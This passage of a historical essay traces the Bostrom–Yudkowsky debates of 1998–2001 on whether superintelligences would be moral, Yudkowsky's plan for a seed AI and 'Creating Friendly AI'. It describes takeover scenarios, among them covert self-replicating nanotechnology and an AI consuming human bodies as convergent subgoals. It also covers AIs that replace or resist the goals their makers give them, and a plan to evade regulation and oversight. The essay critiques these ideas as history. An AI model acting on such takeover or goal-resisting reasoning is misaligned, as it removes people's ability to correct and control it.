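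The danger of delay is a proper answer to Bostrom, since it turns the question into a comparison of risks. Neither man put numbers on these risks, but hypothetical numbers show where they differed. Suppose that a year's delay adds a 1% risk that humanity destroys itself, and raises people's chance of surviving the Singularity from 50% to 60%. Waiting then raises their overall chance of survival from 50% to 59.4% (0.99 × 0.6), so anyone who cares about their survival should wait. Someone who cares only whether the Singularity happens should not wait, because a delay adds a 1% risk that it never happens and brings no benefit. The disagreement about timing therefore depended on RA1, and on whether people know enough about morality to count their own survival as a good.

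Yudkowsky wrote to Hughes that same day that, assuming anything has meaning, he put the probability that the Singularity was good at 98% and the probability that human awareness was good at 40%. He explained that he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself, but would accept extermination if a superintelligence judged it right. Yet even Yudkowsky's own figure of 40% is a strong reason to protect human awareness when doing so takes few resources.

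Bostrom expected Yudkowsky to object that the desire to survive was an accident of evolution. He replied in advance that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too, but are still real. He added that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so their meaning may well depend on human concerns. Yudkowsky rewrote this passage as a defence of the belief that the Earth is flat, with "reality" in place of "morality". His parody works only if moral words refer to something as independent of people as the shape of the Earth, so it again relies on LA1, which Bostrom's remark about language had put in doubt. On this point each man assumed his own view of morality, and neither gave the other a reason to change his mind.

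### "Exactly the wrong answer"

Yudkowsky had admitted that if the PSEs were not bound by morality, there would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except to try. Bostrom replied in his next post, in a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December, that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He argued that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he did not see why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was a different question. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, preferably including one that placed great value on human survival. He thought a delay of a year or two might be worthwhile just to get these goals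 right.

This was the objection that his park benches had implied that summer, and now he was making it directly to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky replied twice on 6 December. In the shorter post, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he and Bostrom were "basically in agreement" about RA1, because Bostrom had accepted that moral knowledge need not be certain. But Bostrom had also pointed out that his argument worked just as well with probabilities, since a moral belief that is only probably true still counts against pursuing a Singularity regardless of the consequences.

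In the longer post, Yudkowsky called the built-in moral drives "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if a superintelligence could recognise good and bad for itself, but its judgement conflicted with a fixed set of values it had been given. He thought it might try to remove the source of the conflict. He also asked Bostrom to define "human", because an AI that had to preserve human beings under too rigid a definition might keep them alive, screaming, for unimaginable lengths of time and prohibit them from uploading or even relieving their boredom. He hoped that errors would cancel out in an AI that looked for the truth, but thought they might build up in an AI with imposed values as it became more intelligent.

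Yudkowsky saw a 1% chance that "AI coercions", as he called such values, could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He thought people would then also have to forbid the enhancement of human intelligence or impose the same coercions on themselves, and that the second option would reduce the chance to one in ten thousand. He believed an AI should look for "*correct* answers, not a particular set of answers". He even considered it immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to people.

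The example of the people who cannot die is the best argument in the post. The AI is neither malicious nor broken, yet it creates a hell by following a benevolent instruction literally. This shows that giving a machine values is dangerous, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's question, because it gives no reason to think a machine without them would want to do good.

Bostrom (1998) replied on 7 December with a more precise proposal. He argued that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by any moral system and how they intended it to apply to particular cases. People therefore had to define a system that placed great value on their survival and their gradual change into posthumans, and give the superintelligence "a strong desire to live by this moral system". Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if they got it wrong. "Then possibly we're fucked," Bostrom answered, but he thought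 good safeguards could reduce the risk. One was a clause allowing humans and their descendants to overrule the system's other laws by democratic decision.

Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed to climb aboard before it picked up speed and get into the driver's seat. He thought people should favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive". He also recommended it as "a wise moral insurance policy", since the universe has enough resources to support a few humans who refuse to upload, and human life might turn out to have great moral value. This last argument should have troubled Yudkowsky more than anything else Bostrom wrote that week. It requires only a reasonable chance that people matter, not knowledge of what is good, and Yudkowsky had conceded that chance three days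 before.

The posts also contain an early use of the word *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with one independent agent at the top. Yudkowsky predicted that if people enhanced their intelligence at the same pace, they would probably "coalesce into a singleton". Bostrom answered that this could easily happen even if they did not. Neither explained the word, so both must have known it already.

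Yudkowsky had urged Bostrom to immediately discuss how to control a superintelligence. Bostrom called it an interesting topic and hoped to write a paper on it over Christmas.

### The Transhumanist FAQ

Bostrom was busy with his doctorate and the *Transhumanist FAQ*, a collectively written question-and-answer introduction to the movement. Bostrom (1999) announced its completion on 20 February in *The FAQ is completed!* It had more than 15,000 words and at least 50 contributors, of whom he especially thanked Kathryn Aegis and Anders Sandberg. The credits in a later copy, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, include Yudkowsky. Bostrom told the list that supporters of transhumanism should accept their opponents' good points and be grateful for them.

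Bostrom had been posting draft answers since the previous summer. In a July draft, he considered how posthumans or superintelligent machines would treat ordinary people. He found this hard to predict but hoped for tolerance and respect, since people live peacefully with their dogs and cats. He admitted that the way people treat farm animals suggests "a much less appealing analogy".

Bostrom's draft on superintelligence followed on 4 August. He distinguished between weak and strong superhuman minds, much as Vinge had, though he suspected that the distinction was not clear-cut. He also used Good's phrase about the last invention, without naming Good. He wrote that the "big question" was how to maximise the chances that superintelligences would benefit humans and not harm them. He thought computer scientists could not answer it alone and would need economists, philosophers, military strategists,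 legislators and even science-fiction writers for "what may be the most important task the human species will ever face".

The August draft left open whether a superintelligence would be moral, but the finished FAQ proposed making tolerance and respect for human well-being "core elements of the programming", as part of "an inviolable moral code". In the draft, Bostrom had expected that people might not program a superintelligence at all, but let a neural network learn from experience as a child does. Such a network would have no obvious place for an inviolable code, so the proposal does not fit easily with the draft.

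Yudkowsky asked Bostrom to add that some people thought the idea "a hideous mistake" from a programming perspective, and that some also questioned whether it was moral. He named himself and Billy Brown, another list member, and thought Moravec might agree. On 21 February Bostrom suggested that he post this objection using CritLink, a tool for attaching comments to web pages. Bostrom also quoted Moravec's latest book, *Robot*, in which Moravec wanted the law to require builders to make robots "securely nice in the first place". Yudkowsky attached his comment that afternoon. He explained that he had based his guess about Moravec on a 1986 review, in which Moravec asked why far more intelligent machines should exist only to keep people in luxury.

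### The compromise of 24 February

Brown objected that an inviolable code was mind control and that superintelligent beings would eventually escape it. Bostrom replied on 23 February that changing an existing person's values without consent is wrong because that person has rights. But someone who designs a new mind, he argued, is choosing which person will exist, as is someone who brings up a child, and nobody yet exists whose rights the choice could violate. He added that the new mind would not try to escape, because a being with a fundamental value by definition "*doesn't want to change it*". He pointed out that Brown knew where his own survival instinct came from and was not trying to abolish it for that reason.

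Yudkowsky replied within an hour and a half that he *was* trying to abolish his, because an instinct that had evolved to help his ancestors reproduce was unlikely to match what was right. He also claimed, as a formal result, that any goal system that reasons with probabilities will produce new goals, whatever goals it starts with.

The next day Bostrom replied "What?!?" and offered a compromise. People would give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value but leave them completely free to think about morality. Once they were intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes, people would also let them change their own motives. If there was an objective morality, they would discover it and adopt it in place of the values they had started with. Only early and limited machines would need coercive rules, such as one that makes a household robot shut down if it is about to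 fall down a staircase.

Yudkowsky answered, "As a rational outcome of the debate, I'd be happy." The compromise was good because each man got what he wanted if his view was correct. If there is an objective good that any mind will want to pursue once it discovers it, the AI will end up pursuing it. If there isn't, or if knowing the good is not enough to motivate the AI, it will keep respecting human rights.

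Yudkowsky still worried about the starting value. He distinguished *Arbitrary* goals, which programmers impose at startup and have to protect with special code, from *Interim* goals, which an AI derives from what it knows and which programmers protect by explaining their reasons to it. His formal result was meant to show that any AI would derive Interim goals. The derivation begins with a blank slate and the same cancelling step as the December chain. The AI then applies general rules, such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it", to the unknown goal, which gives it a reason to think about what is valuable. An AI that starts with the goal of making humans happy would also calculate for itself how much their happiness mattered. Its answer would probably differ slightly from the value it was given, and Yudkowsky feared that even such a trivial conflict could drive the AI insane.

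On 25 February Bostrom raised two objections to the blank slate. He argued that people who know absolutely nothing about objective values have no reason to search for them, because the search itself might have "a horribly negative utility". If a search is as likely to be worth −100 as +100, its expected value is zero. To recommend anything, Yudkowsky had to assume that people already knew something about what is good.

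Yudkowsky had claimed some knowledge of morality two days earlier, when he wrote that joy was more likely to be good than pain and that higher intelligence was more likely to lead to the best future. As Bostrom had pointed out in December, anyone who can judge that joy is probably good can also judge that killing everyone is probably bad. Yudkowsky's argument works only if people know enough about morality to favour creating a superintelligence, but too little to favour their own survival. Yudkowsky did not reply to this objection, and that evening he suggested that they forget about objective morality.

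Bostrom's other objection was weaker. He held that rational people do what best satisfies their present preferences, so someone who most wants to play the video game *Duke Nukem* can rationally do that and ignore objective values. But this definition of rationality takes preferences as given, so it cannot help with Yudkowsky's question, which was what preferences to have.

### Can a mind have reasons to change its fundamental values?

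With morality set aside, Yudkowsky argued that an AI does not need initial goals and that superintelligences probably have no goal systems. He considered goals an accident of the way human minds work. Bostrom replied on 27 February that intelligent behaviour requires a purpose because it means purposeful action. Even an emotionless military commander has to know what outcome he is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky was talking about a separate part of the mind that stores goals, while Bostrom was talking about any outcome that a mind consistently works towards. An AI could consistently work towards an outcome without having such a part, and the lack of one would make no difference to people in its way.

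The next day Bostrom told Brown that people judge their lesser values by their more fundamental ones. He argued that they have nothing deeper by which to judge the fundamental ones, so they do not change these deliberately, with one exception. Yudkowsky thought this was simply wrong, because people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. His own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to "serve humanity", then to "bring about a Singularity" and finally to "do what is right". The night before, he had recalled that his whole moral system had twice collapsed and re-formed within five seconds, once when he read a sentence in Vinge's *True Names* about creating intelligences greater than our own. Brown had had similar experiences but preferred to spend several days checking the results. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people should concentrate on making an AI sane and giving it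 all the facts.

On 1 March Bostrom answered that fundamental values can change without a rational choice, as they may at puberty. He added that the values people profess are often "official policies" rather than what motivates them; otherwise, more people would suffer torment for their beliefs. When people find that two of their values conflict, he argued, they settle on a weighted sum of the two, which shows that neither was fundamental. He found "do what is right" about as informative as "do what is the best thing to do".

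Yudkowsky challenged this on 2 March, asking, "So fundamental values are... whatever values don't change?" If Bostrom counted every value that changed as non-fundamental, his claim would be true by definition and could not be used to predict what an AI would do. Yudkowsky asked him which parts of a mind he meant and why his AIs would not revise their values in the same way.

On 3 March Bostrom described RatioBot, a robot in a small two-dimensional world. It has a list that gives every possible state of this world a number. It simulates all possible sequences of moves, ten moves ahead, and carries out the one that leads to the state with the highest number. A more advanced version, RatioBot II, looks further ahead and sets itself intermediate goals. These goals change as it plans, but its fundamental values, which are those on the list, do not. Bostrom admitted that a human-level AI might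 still revise its values unless they were very clear. He thought he knew his own values roughly. He wanted everybody to be able to live as long as they liked and to develop into new kinds of beings, with some preference for his friends and for people already alive.

That night Yudkowsky replied that human minds do not work like RatioBot. He said people have innate desires, which stay the same, and purposes, which override those desires. In his account, a purpose is a belief about what one ought to do, and it changes when its justification fails. He then asked whether Bostrom would change his mind or refuse to listen if a Power told him that all Powers shared his exact values, except that "blissful" was not on their list.

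RatioBot shows that a machine can plan well while having values that no argument can change. Planning further ahead would not change its list. Yudkowsky's account of purposes does not refute this, because he offered it as a description of humans and wrote that an AI need not be the same. Yet a few lines later he predicted that AIs would replace any goals people gave them, "no matter what we do to prevent it". His account of human purposes does not support such a strong claim, and in 2004 he wrote that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. But RatioBot cannot learn or rewrite its own program, so it is poor evidence that values would survive in a seed AI, which does both.

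### How people would give a machine its values

Bostrom had said which values he wanted, but not how to put them into a machine. Brown called this the root of their disagreement. He imagined an AI that starts from the rule that harming humans is wrong, extends it step by step to all living things, and blows up a McDonald's to save the cows. On 25 February Bostrom answered that people could easily avoid this by giving the superintelligence a desire to interpret its values as its creators had intended. He thought the problem was easier with a superintelligence than with a lesser machine, because people could state its values in a human language. But he had already told Brown on 24 February that a thorough understanding of human morality would not be enough, and that "the will must also be there."

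Bostrom relied on confinement and close supervision for AIs at about the human level. Yudkowsky objected that an AI's goals would have to last beyond that stage, and that people would not understand a seed AI that was still growing. It would have a built-in sense for program code, which people lack, so people trying to understand it would be like a blind man studying a painting pixel by pixel. This is a serious difficulty for Bostrom, because a superintelligence could understand what its creators meant without having any desire to respect it. They would have to give it that desire earlier, while it still understood them poorly, since it might be too late once it understood them perfectly.

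Bostrom expected the market to favour friendly robots, since few people would buy nasty ones, and he wanted dangerous ones banned because some buyers wouldn't care about the danger. He still feared that natural selection among AIs could produce selfish ones that would annihilate humanity and steal its resources. Yudkowsky asked who would be "dumb enough" to build an AI that wanted to survive, reproduce and compete. Bostrom suspected that many people would. Yudkowsky replied that, in that case, he would have to create his own AI first. He promised to oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but added that any mind intelligent enough to wipe it out without risking a horrible mistake would also be able to do so despite his opposition.

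Neither man proposed an AI that would want its programmers to correct its goals. Yudkowsky's AI would doubt its goals, and programmers could reason with it, but it would have no reason to accept a correction that did not convince it. Bostrom's would keep the goals it had. He wanted people to be able to overrule it by vote but did not explain how to make this work. Neither man suggested a way to test, before a machine became too powerful to stop, whether it had the values its builders intended. They also did not argue that a machine with a harmless-looking goal might have reason to take the resources people need to live. In these posts, Bostrom feared machines that were wicked, selfish or badly programmed, while Yudkowsky feared that imposed goals would drive an AI insane.

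## How Yudkowsky came to see AI as a danger, 1998–2000

On 11 March 1999, eight days after his last known post in the debate with Bostrom, Yudkowsky started a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity. Over the next year and a half he wrote a detailed plan for bringing it about and co-founded an institute to carry out the plan. He still believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would do what was right, and the catastrophe he hoped to prevent was a war fought with nanotechnology. He later said that he first had doubts about AI itself in 2000 and did not give up his old view until late 2002.

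### "Coding a Transhuman AI" and the Singularitarians

In 1998, Yudkowsky published "Coding a Transhuman AI", a web page on how to build a seed AI. He called the AI Elisson and built it from modules, each covering one subject. A module would let the AI represent the things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts related to its goals, and invent new designs. He wrote the page for programmers and committed readers, not for newcomers. The danger he warned against that year was imposing goals on an AI, which he meant his interim goal system to avoid.

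The new list was for "Singularitarians". According to Timelines, Yudkowsky published "The Singularitarian Principles" on 1 January 2000, the same day as the first full version of his plan. Another list, SL4, followed in February. It was named after "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he used to rate how much future technology a reader could accept calmly.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the ability to take the Singularity seriously was "90% of the definition of a Singularitarian". He wanted Singularitarians to lead the work because he thought they would not lose their nerve when it was time to run the final program. He also warned them not to think themselves better than other programmers, and said that if a Singularitarian and an outsider disagreed about the software, whoever was right should win.

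### What Yudkowsky planned

Yudkowsky wrote in his notes that he saw how to "map out the full Path to the Singularity" before dawn on 28 April 1999. He told the list about the plan in September, under the title "Creating the Singularity". The surviving copy dates from April 2001 and includes notes he added after the institute's founding, so some of its wording may be later than January 2000.

He worked backwards from Elisson to find projects that programmers could start at once:

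1. *Flare*, a programming language that would make it easy to attach notes to a program about what each part was for.
2. *Aicore*, a free, open-source AI that would help programmers find bugs and write software. Companies would adopt it to save money, and an industry would grow up around it.
3. A *self-optimising compiler*, an idea he credited to Dan Clemmensen, which would let the AI understand and rewrite its own code.
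4. *Elisson*, a seed AI that would run on a rented supercomputer.

Yudkowsky asked programmers to volunteer, writers to spread the idea and wealthy people in Silicon Valley to fund the project. He estimated that an institute needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. He asked someone else to run it, because he did not think he had a founder's personality. He also wanted supporters to resist regulation of AI and evade it if it passed, if necessary by moving the project abroad or continuing it anonymously.

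He thought Elisson was very unlikely to stop at human level. He argued that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, so an AI near human level should become sharply better at improving itself. It would then use a small laboratory to develop nanotechnology, probably within days. Tiny machines would "quietly reproduce" around the world, and the Singularity would become public only once there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

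Under this plan, a few engineers would hand control of the world to a program without telling anyone. The plan makes sense only if the program can be trusted to do the right thing, an assumption Bostrom had been disputing for two months.

### Why AI had to come before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that could kill everyone. He imagined powerful organisations racing to develop weapons and immediately using them for blackmail or attack, while individuals tried to seize control of them. He argued that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked these limitations. He admitted that he found it hard to picture how events would unfold.

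He then estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Expected date | Years after nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier | – |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Devices that link brains to computers | 2020 | 10 |
| Contributions from people whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 | 20 |
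| Uploading | 2040 | 30 |

Judged by these dates alone, re-engineered adults would have been a better choice than AI, but Yudkowsky chose AI because he thought money and effort could speed it up more easily. For AI to arrive before nanotechnology, its supporters had to bring it forward by at least ten years, so he set a target of 2005 to 2010. Uploading was thirty years behind and harder to accelerate. He did not propose slowing nanotechnology instead, because he believed trying to suppress a technology "only inflicts more damage".

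To compare strategies, he multiplied the probability of each possible future by its value and added up the results. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to a nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. Another lowers these chances to 20% and 45%. The second action makes war 10 percentage points less likely and the Singularity 5 points less likely, so it is better if the world would lose more than half as much from the war as it would gain from the Singularity. The comparison depends on how much the probabilities change, not on their starting values.

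The method is sound, but Yudkowsky treated the Singularity as a single outcome with a single value. If an AI built in a hurry has a probability *q* of killing everyone, and nanotechnology has a probability *n* of doing so if it comes first, then people are safer with AI first only when *q* is smaller than *n*. He estimated when nanotechnology would arrive and argued at length that it was dangerous, but he did not estimate *q*. He wrote that people could not "afford to be picky" about the kind of Singularity they got.

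His definition of failure also leaves this risk out. He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the Singularity for ever. An AI that killed every human would itself be intelligent life, so human extinction would not count as failure in that case. He added, though, that most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, and that billions of deaths in a war would probably count as "at least a partial failure".

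The deadline was wrong too. Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build copies of themselves and almost anything else atom by atom, would arrive between 2002 and 2020. No such machines exist in 2026. By his own reasoning, there would have been time for a slower and more careful approach to AI.

In case nanotechnology arrived before AI, Yudkowsky proposed designing survival stations in space in advance, so that some people would outlive a war. He thought it would be even more effective to design a "brute-force" seed AI for the very powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities. He was confident that if intelligence survived in the solar system, "there will be a Singularity, sooner or later".

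### What he thought could go wrong with AI

Yudkowsky wrote that if AI took over ordinary programming everywhere before the Singularity, the result could be nearly as bad as nanotechnology. He worried, among other things, that productivity would rise too fast for the economy to adapt, causing mass unemployment. He therefore wanted people to develop stabilising uses first, such as AI teachers. He also wanted later versions of Aicore to have a "safe" goal system, with almost all the precautions that a real AI would need.

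Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was that the institute's board would lose its nerve when Elisson was nearly ready to run. The board would be made up of donors who had never really come to terms with the Singularity, and it might stop the research or insist on rules like Asimov's Laws of Robotics. To prevent this, he wanted the engineers to be free to take the code and start another institute. The original institute would publish its accounts and even its salaries, which would make leaving easier.

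These rules protect the engineers from the board, but nothing in them protects other people from the engineers. Yudkowsky argued that choosing the AI's goals was an engineering question, and that the people who understood the AI best should decide it. He feared that if it became a political question, governments and television commentators would claim a say too. His argument is reasonable if there is one correct answer and the AI will find it. But if the AI will do whatever its makers program it to do, people with different wishes have good reason to fight over its goals, and the engineers' knowledge of the code does not entitle them to choose for everyone else.

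### The founding of the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. Timelines dates the founding to 27 July 2000. Brian Atkins provided the initial funding that Yudkowsky had been looking for. The institute began accepting public donations in April 2001, after receiving tax-exempt status.

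By the time of the founding, Yudkowsky had revised "Coding a Transhuman AI". He rushed out version 2.0a on 18 May 2000 for a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and published version 2.2.0 on 7 September. Revising it convinced him that building a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought. On 1 September he marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. He now thought a private team could build the seed AI in three stages, without the AI industry or open-source volunteers he had expected to need. In his note he gave these technical reasons and did not mention any new danger from AI.

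### Yudkowsky's account of 2008

In September 2008 Yudkowsky described in a series of blog posts how he had changed his mind, calling his younger selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2000" and so on. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he dated his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless".

He could answer with his old argument that if life is meaningless, nothing is right, including respecting people's preferences. But he saw that people with such preferences would still have a practical reason to oppose his project and support a rival that would respect them. The conflict would begin before anyone knew whether life had meaning, and it could stop the project even if life did have meaning.

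Yudkowsky also thought of Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably not want to die even in a meaningless universe. He felt that someone who helped him out of altruism should not have cause to regret it, so he started to work out a fallback morality for an AI that found no objective good. He had previously left the content of morality for the AI to discover, but now he had to ask what a programmer would write into the machine. In 2008 he thought that this practice had mattered far more than his reasons for starting.

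He did not yet accept that his old view was wrong. *[SEQ RERUN] Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a reader's summary of the next post, describes the fallback as a contingency plan that gave him "a line of retreat". He could now question his belief in an objective good a little at a time, because he had a plan in case it proved false.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky dates the real break in his thinking to after he wrote a paper on general intelligence in 2002. Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, asked whether his design for an AI stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it. He changed his view while writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces a particular outcome without thinking. He came to see the device, natural selection and human intelligence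 as *optimization processes*, meaning that each steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

Such a process needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a way of ranking the outcomes. It does not need to want anything or to judge whether its goal is worthwhile. With a different ranking, the same process will pursue different outcomes, so greater intelligence does not make the goal any better.

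Yudkowsky then reexamined his old interim goal system and concluded that an AI built that way would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with "computers without programs to run" and stored energy that nobody used. It would have done so without malice or any fault in its reasoning.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002. He decided to stop trying to build an AI until he knew how to do it safely. He wrote that he had long accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but had believed that if people survived it, the Singularity could not go wrong. His plan of 2000 supports this account.

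### Where his memory and the documents differ

Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 he was unsure what order these events came in, "let alone what year". One reader recalled that the change mostly happened about a year earlier. Some of Yudkowsky's other recollections can be compared with texts from the time.

| Subject | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Texts from the time |
|---|---|---|
| The "formal" argument for acting as if life has meaning | The work of "Eliezer1997" | He posted it step by step in December 1998 |
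| The wish to survive even if nothing is objectively good | It occurred to him in 2000 | Bostrom appealed to it on the list in December 1998 |
| Safety before 2000 | His strategies took no account of Friendly AI | In February 1999 he said he would be happy with an AI that started out respecting human rights |
| Giving up open-source AI | One of the few changes he made once he saw that AI could be dangerous | His note gives only technical and organisational reasons |

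Yudkowsky's memory of his early thinking about safety is too harsh. He had thought about how an AI's goals might go wrong, but he mainly feared that people would impose bad ones. On open-source AI, both accounts could be true, since he may have left a reason out of the note. Bostrom's post is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory, because it means he had encountered the idea at least a year before he remembers having it.

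Yudkowsky does not name Bostrom in any of the four posts about the change. He mentions Atkins and Gilliam, but says that the decisive idea came from his own story. Elsewhere in the series he recalls that "someone" once asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, and that he dismissed the question as denial. Bostrom had raised this objection in a message that Yudkowsky quoted on 6 December 1998, but Sullivan had asked something similar in 1996, and the wording Yudkowsky remembers matches neither. Yudkowsky had read Bostrom's arguments, and they may well have contributed to his doubt in 2000, but the evidence does not show that they changed his mind.

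### The first use of "Friendly AI"

The term "Friendly AI" is difficult to date. The institute's official purpose for 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but Timelines takes this wording from the institute's annual tax returns. A charity files its return after the year ends, so the wording does not prove that the founders used the term in July 2000.

The earliest firmly dated use of the term "Friendly AI" is in the title of "Creating Friendly AI", which Yudkowsky released as version 0.9 on 18 April 2001. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he explains "Friendly" as benevolent. The term is probably somewhat older than the release, since such a long text must have taken some time to write. If he correctly remembers starting work on the problem while Atkins was funding the institute, he most likely adopted the term between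 the summer of 2000 and the following spring.

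## Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI", 2001

Yudkowsky's announcement of the book shows that he was using the term "Friendly AI" by September 2000, about two months after the institute's founding. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) reminded the Extropian list on 18 April that he had taken time off from "Coding a Transhuman AI" the previous September to write "a small subpaper" with that name. By April the subpaper was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper.

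### Versions 0.9 and 1.0

The copy kept by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ends with a version history.

| Date in 2001 | Version | Size | What Yudkowsky did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | 0.2 | 187K | Put a draft online without linking to it |
| 18 April | 0.9 | 748K | Circulated it for comment |
| 18 May | 0.9.02 | 782K | Made it a separate document |
| 12 June | 0.9.05 | 909K | Expanded several sections |
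| 15 June | 1.0 | 909K | Formally released it |

In April the text was called "Friendly AI" and was the fourth part of "Coding a Transhuman AI". In May Yudkowsky split that document into "General Intelligence and Seed AI", on how to make a machine intelligent, and "Creating Friendly AI", on how to make it benevolent. Version 1.0 is about a fifth longer than version 0.9, but the April contents list already has the main ideas. In June he gathered his explanation of how goals get their value into a new section near the front of the design chapter. He also renamed "causal rewrite semantics" to "causal validity semantics" and dropped the word "secret" from "The secret actual definition of Friendliness". With version 1.0 the institute released guidelines that condensed his recommendations for other developers.

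### What the design had to withstand

Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one that makes plans in the real world and acts to benefit people and not to harm them. He wanted a design that would work however intelligent the AI became. That ruled out any method that relied on the AI staying limited or believing something false.

Yudkowsky compared designing a Friendly AI to building a toll bridge. Someone forecasting the bridge's income should assume that half as many people as expected will use it, but the engineer should assume ten times as many as expected, most of them in heavy trucks. He therefore planned for an AI that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology and can hide its thoughts. He also planned for its programmers having made fundamental philosophical errors.

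His reason was the size of the stakes. A traffic-control AI could endanger a few million drivers and pedestrians, but a superintelligence could endanger everyone. With six billion people alive in 2001, a 0.1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of six million lives, so it deserves about as much preparation as a certain loss of a few million. In his plan of January 2000 he had treated the Singularity as one outcome with one value. Now he wrote that success and failure could both have arbitrarily large consequences, and that the future of humanity depended on which occurred.

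Yudkowsky divided the problem of building a Friendly AI into three parts. *Content* is getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, *acquisition* is getting it to learn what Friendliness is, and *structure* is getting it to want to learn. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest part, but that anyone able to build a dangerous AI would already have solved most of it. He considered only structure unique to Friendly AI, and devoted most of the book to it.

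Yudkowsky assumed that the AI's goals would follow "volition-based Friendliness". The AI should not cause, and should try to prevent, any pain, death or change that people have not chosen. It should otherwise help people get what they ask for. He thought that death might be wrong only because somebody does not want to die. One possible result was a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space and make it physically impossible to harm anyone without their permission.

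### Why an AI would not resent its makers

*What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction published on Ray Kurzweil's website on 3 May 2001, contrasts Friendly AI with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argues that such films lead people to worry about the wrong things.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A person would feel the urge to hit back at once. A young AI would notice only that a fist had hit its nose, and might decide to stand somewhere else next time. To decide to retaliate, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that the attacker wanted to damage this AI in particular, and that hitting back would change what the attacker did later. People don't need to work any of this out, because they evolved the urge to hit back.

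People often told Yudkowsky that an AI would find retaliation useful and, to save time, turn it into an instinct. He answered that the instinct would save a fast computer perhaps 1% of its response time, but would sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so harmed its real goals. An AI that judged the change by those goals would reject it.

He explained selfishness in the same way. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so it gave each animal goals centred on itself, but nothing comparable does this to a program. In his view, an AI without self-interest has nothing to suppress, unlike a person who acts selflessly. He thought self-serving beliefs evolved too. If four people want to lead a tribe whose members are good at detecting lies, the one who sincerely overestimates himself can make the best promises without lying. He argued that a mind without that history is as likely to favour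 a randomly chosen tadpole as itself. He also thought resentment of low status evolved because overthrowing a chief brought food and mates.

Yudkowsky accepted that an AI may protect itself even without an instinct for self-preservation. He called aims that serve almost any goal "convergent subgoals". Becoming more capable is one, and surviving usually is too. He also listed turning human bodies into computing material, which would help with many goals at least slightly, so an AI would do it unless its goals gave it a reason not to. In his example, an AI uses up the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, much as in Bostrom's "Existential Risks". An AI could therefore kill everyone without malice, resentment or selfishness. Neither man had made this argument in their debate of 1998–1999.

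In his argument about instincts, Yudkowsky was right that resentful or self-protective behaviour needs a cause, but he gave little attention to the possibility that an AI could learn it from human writing. He expected a young AI to read archives of the internet, and he mentioned in a footnote that a fairly stupid one might copy the idea of punching back from human literature, or burst into tears. The leading models of 2026 learn first by predicting human writing, so they can reproduce such behaviour even though they did not evolve it.

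### Subgoals that depend on a Friendly supergoal

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal, the only goal it pursues for its own sake. All its other goals, including survival and self-improvement, are subgoals. The AI values each subgoal only as much as it expects that subgoal to contribute to Friendliness.

He illustrated the mechanism with an AI that wants to make a loud noise, worth 100 points. During a storm it notices that thunder follows flashes of light. It can make its monitor flash at a cost of 1 point, and it is 80% sure that flashes cause the noise. If they do, a flash should work 95% of the time. It tries one and hears nothing. The probability that flashes cause the noise is now:

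(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 17%

Leaving out the small chance that real lightning strikes at the same moment, the value of another flash changes as follows.

| Situation | Probability that flashes cause noise | Value of flashing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flash | 80% | 75 |
| After one failure | 17% | 14.8 |
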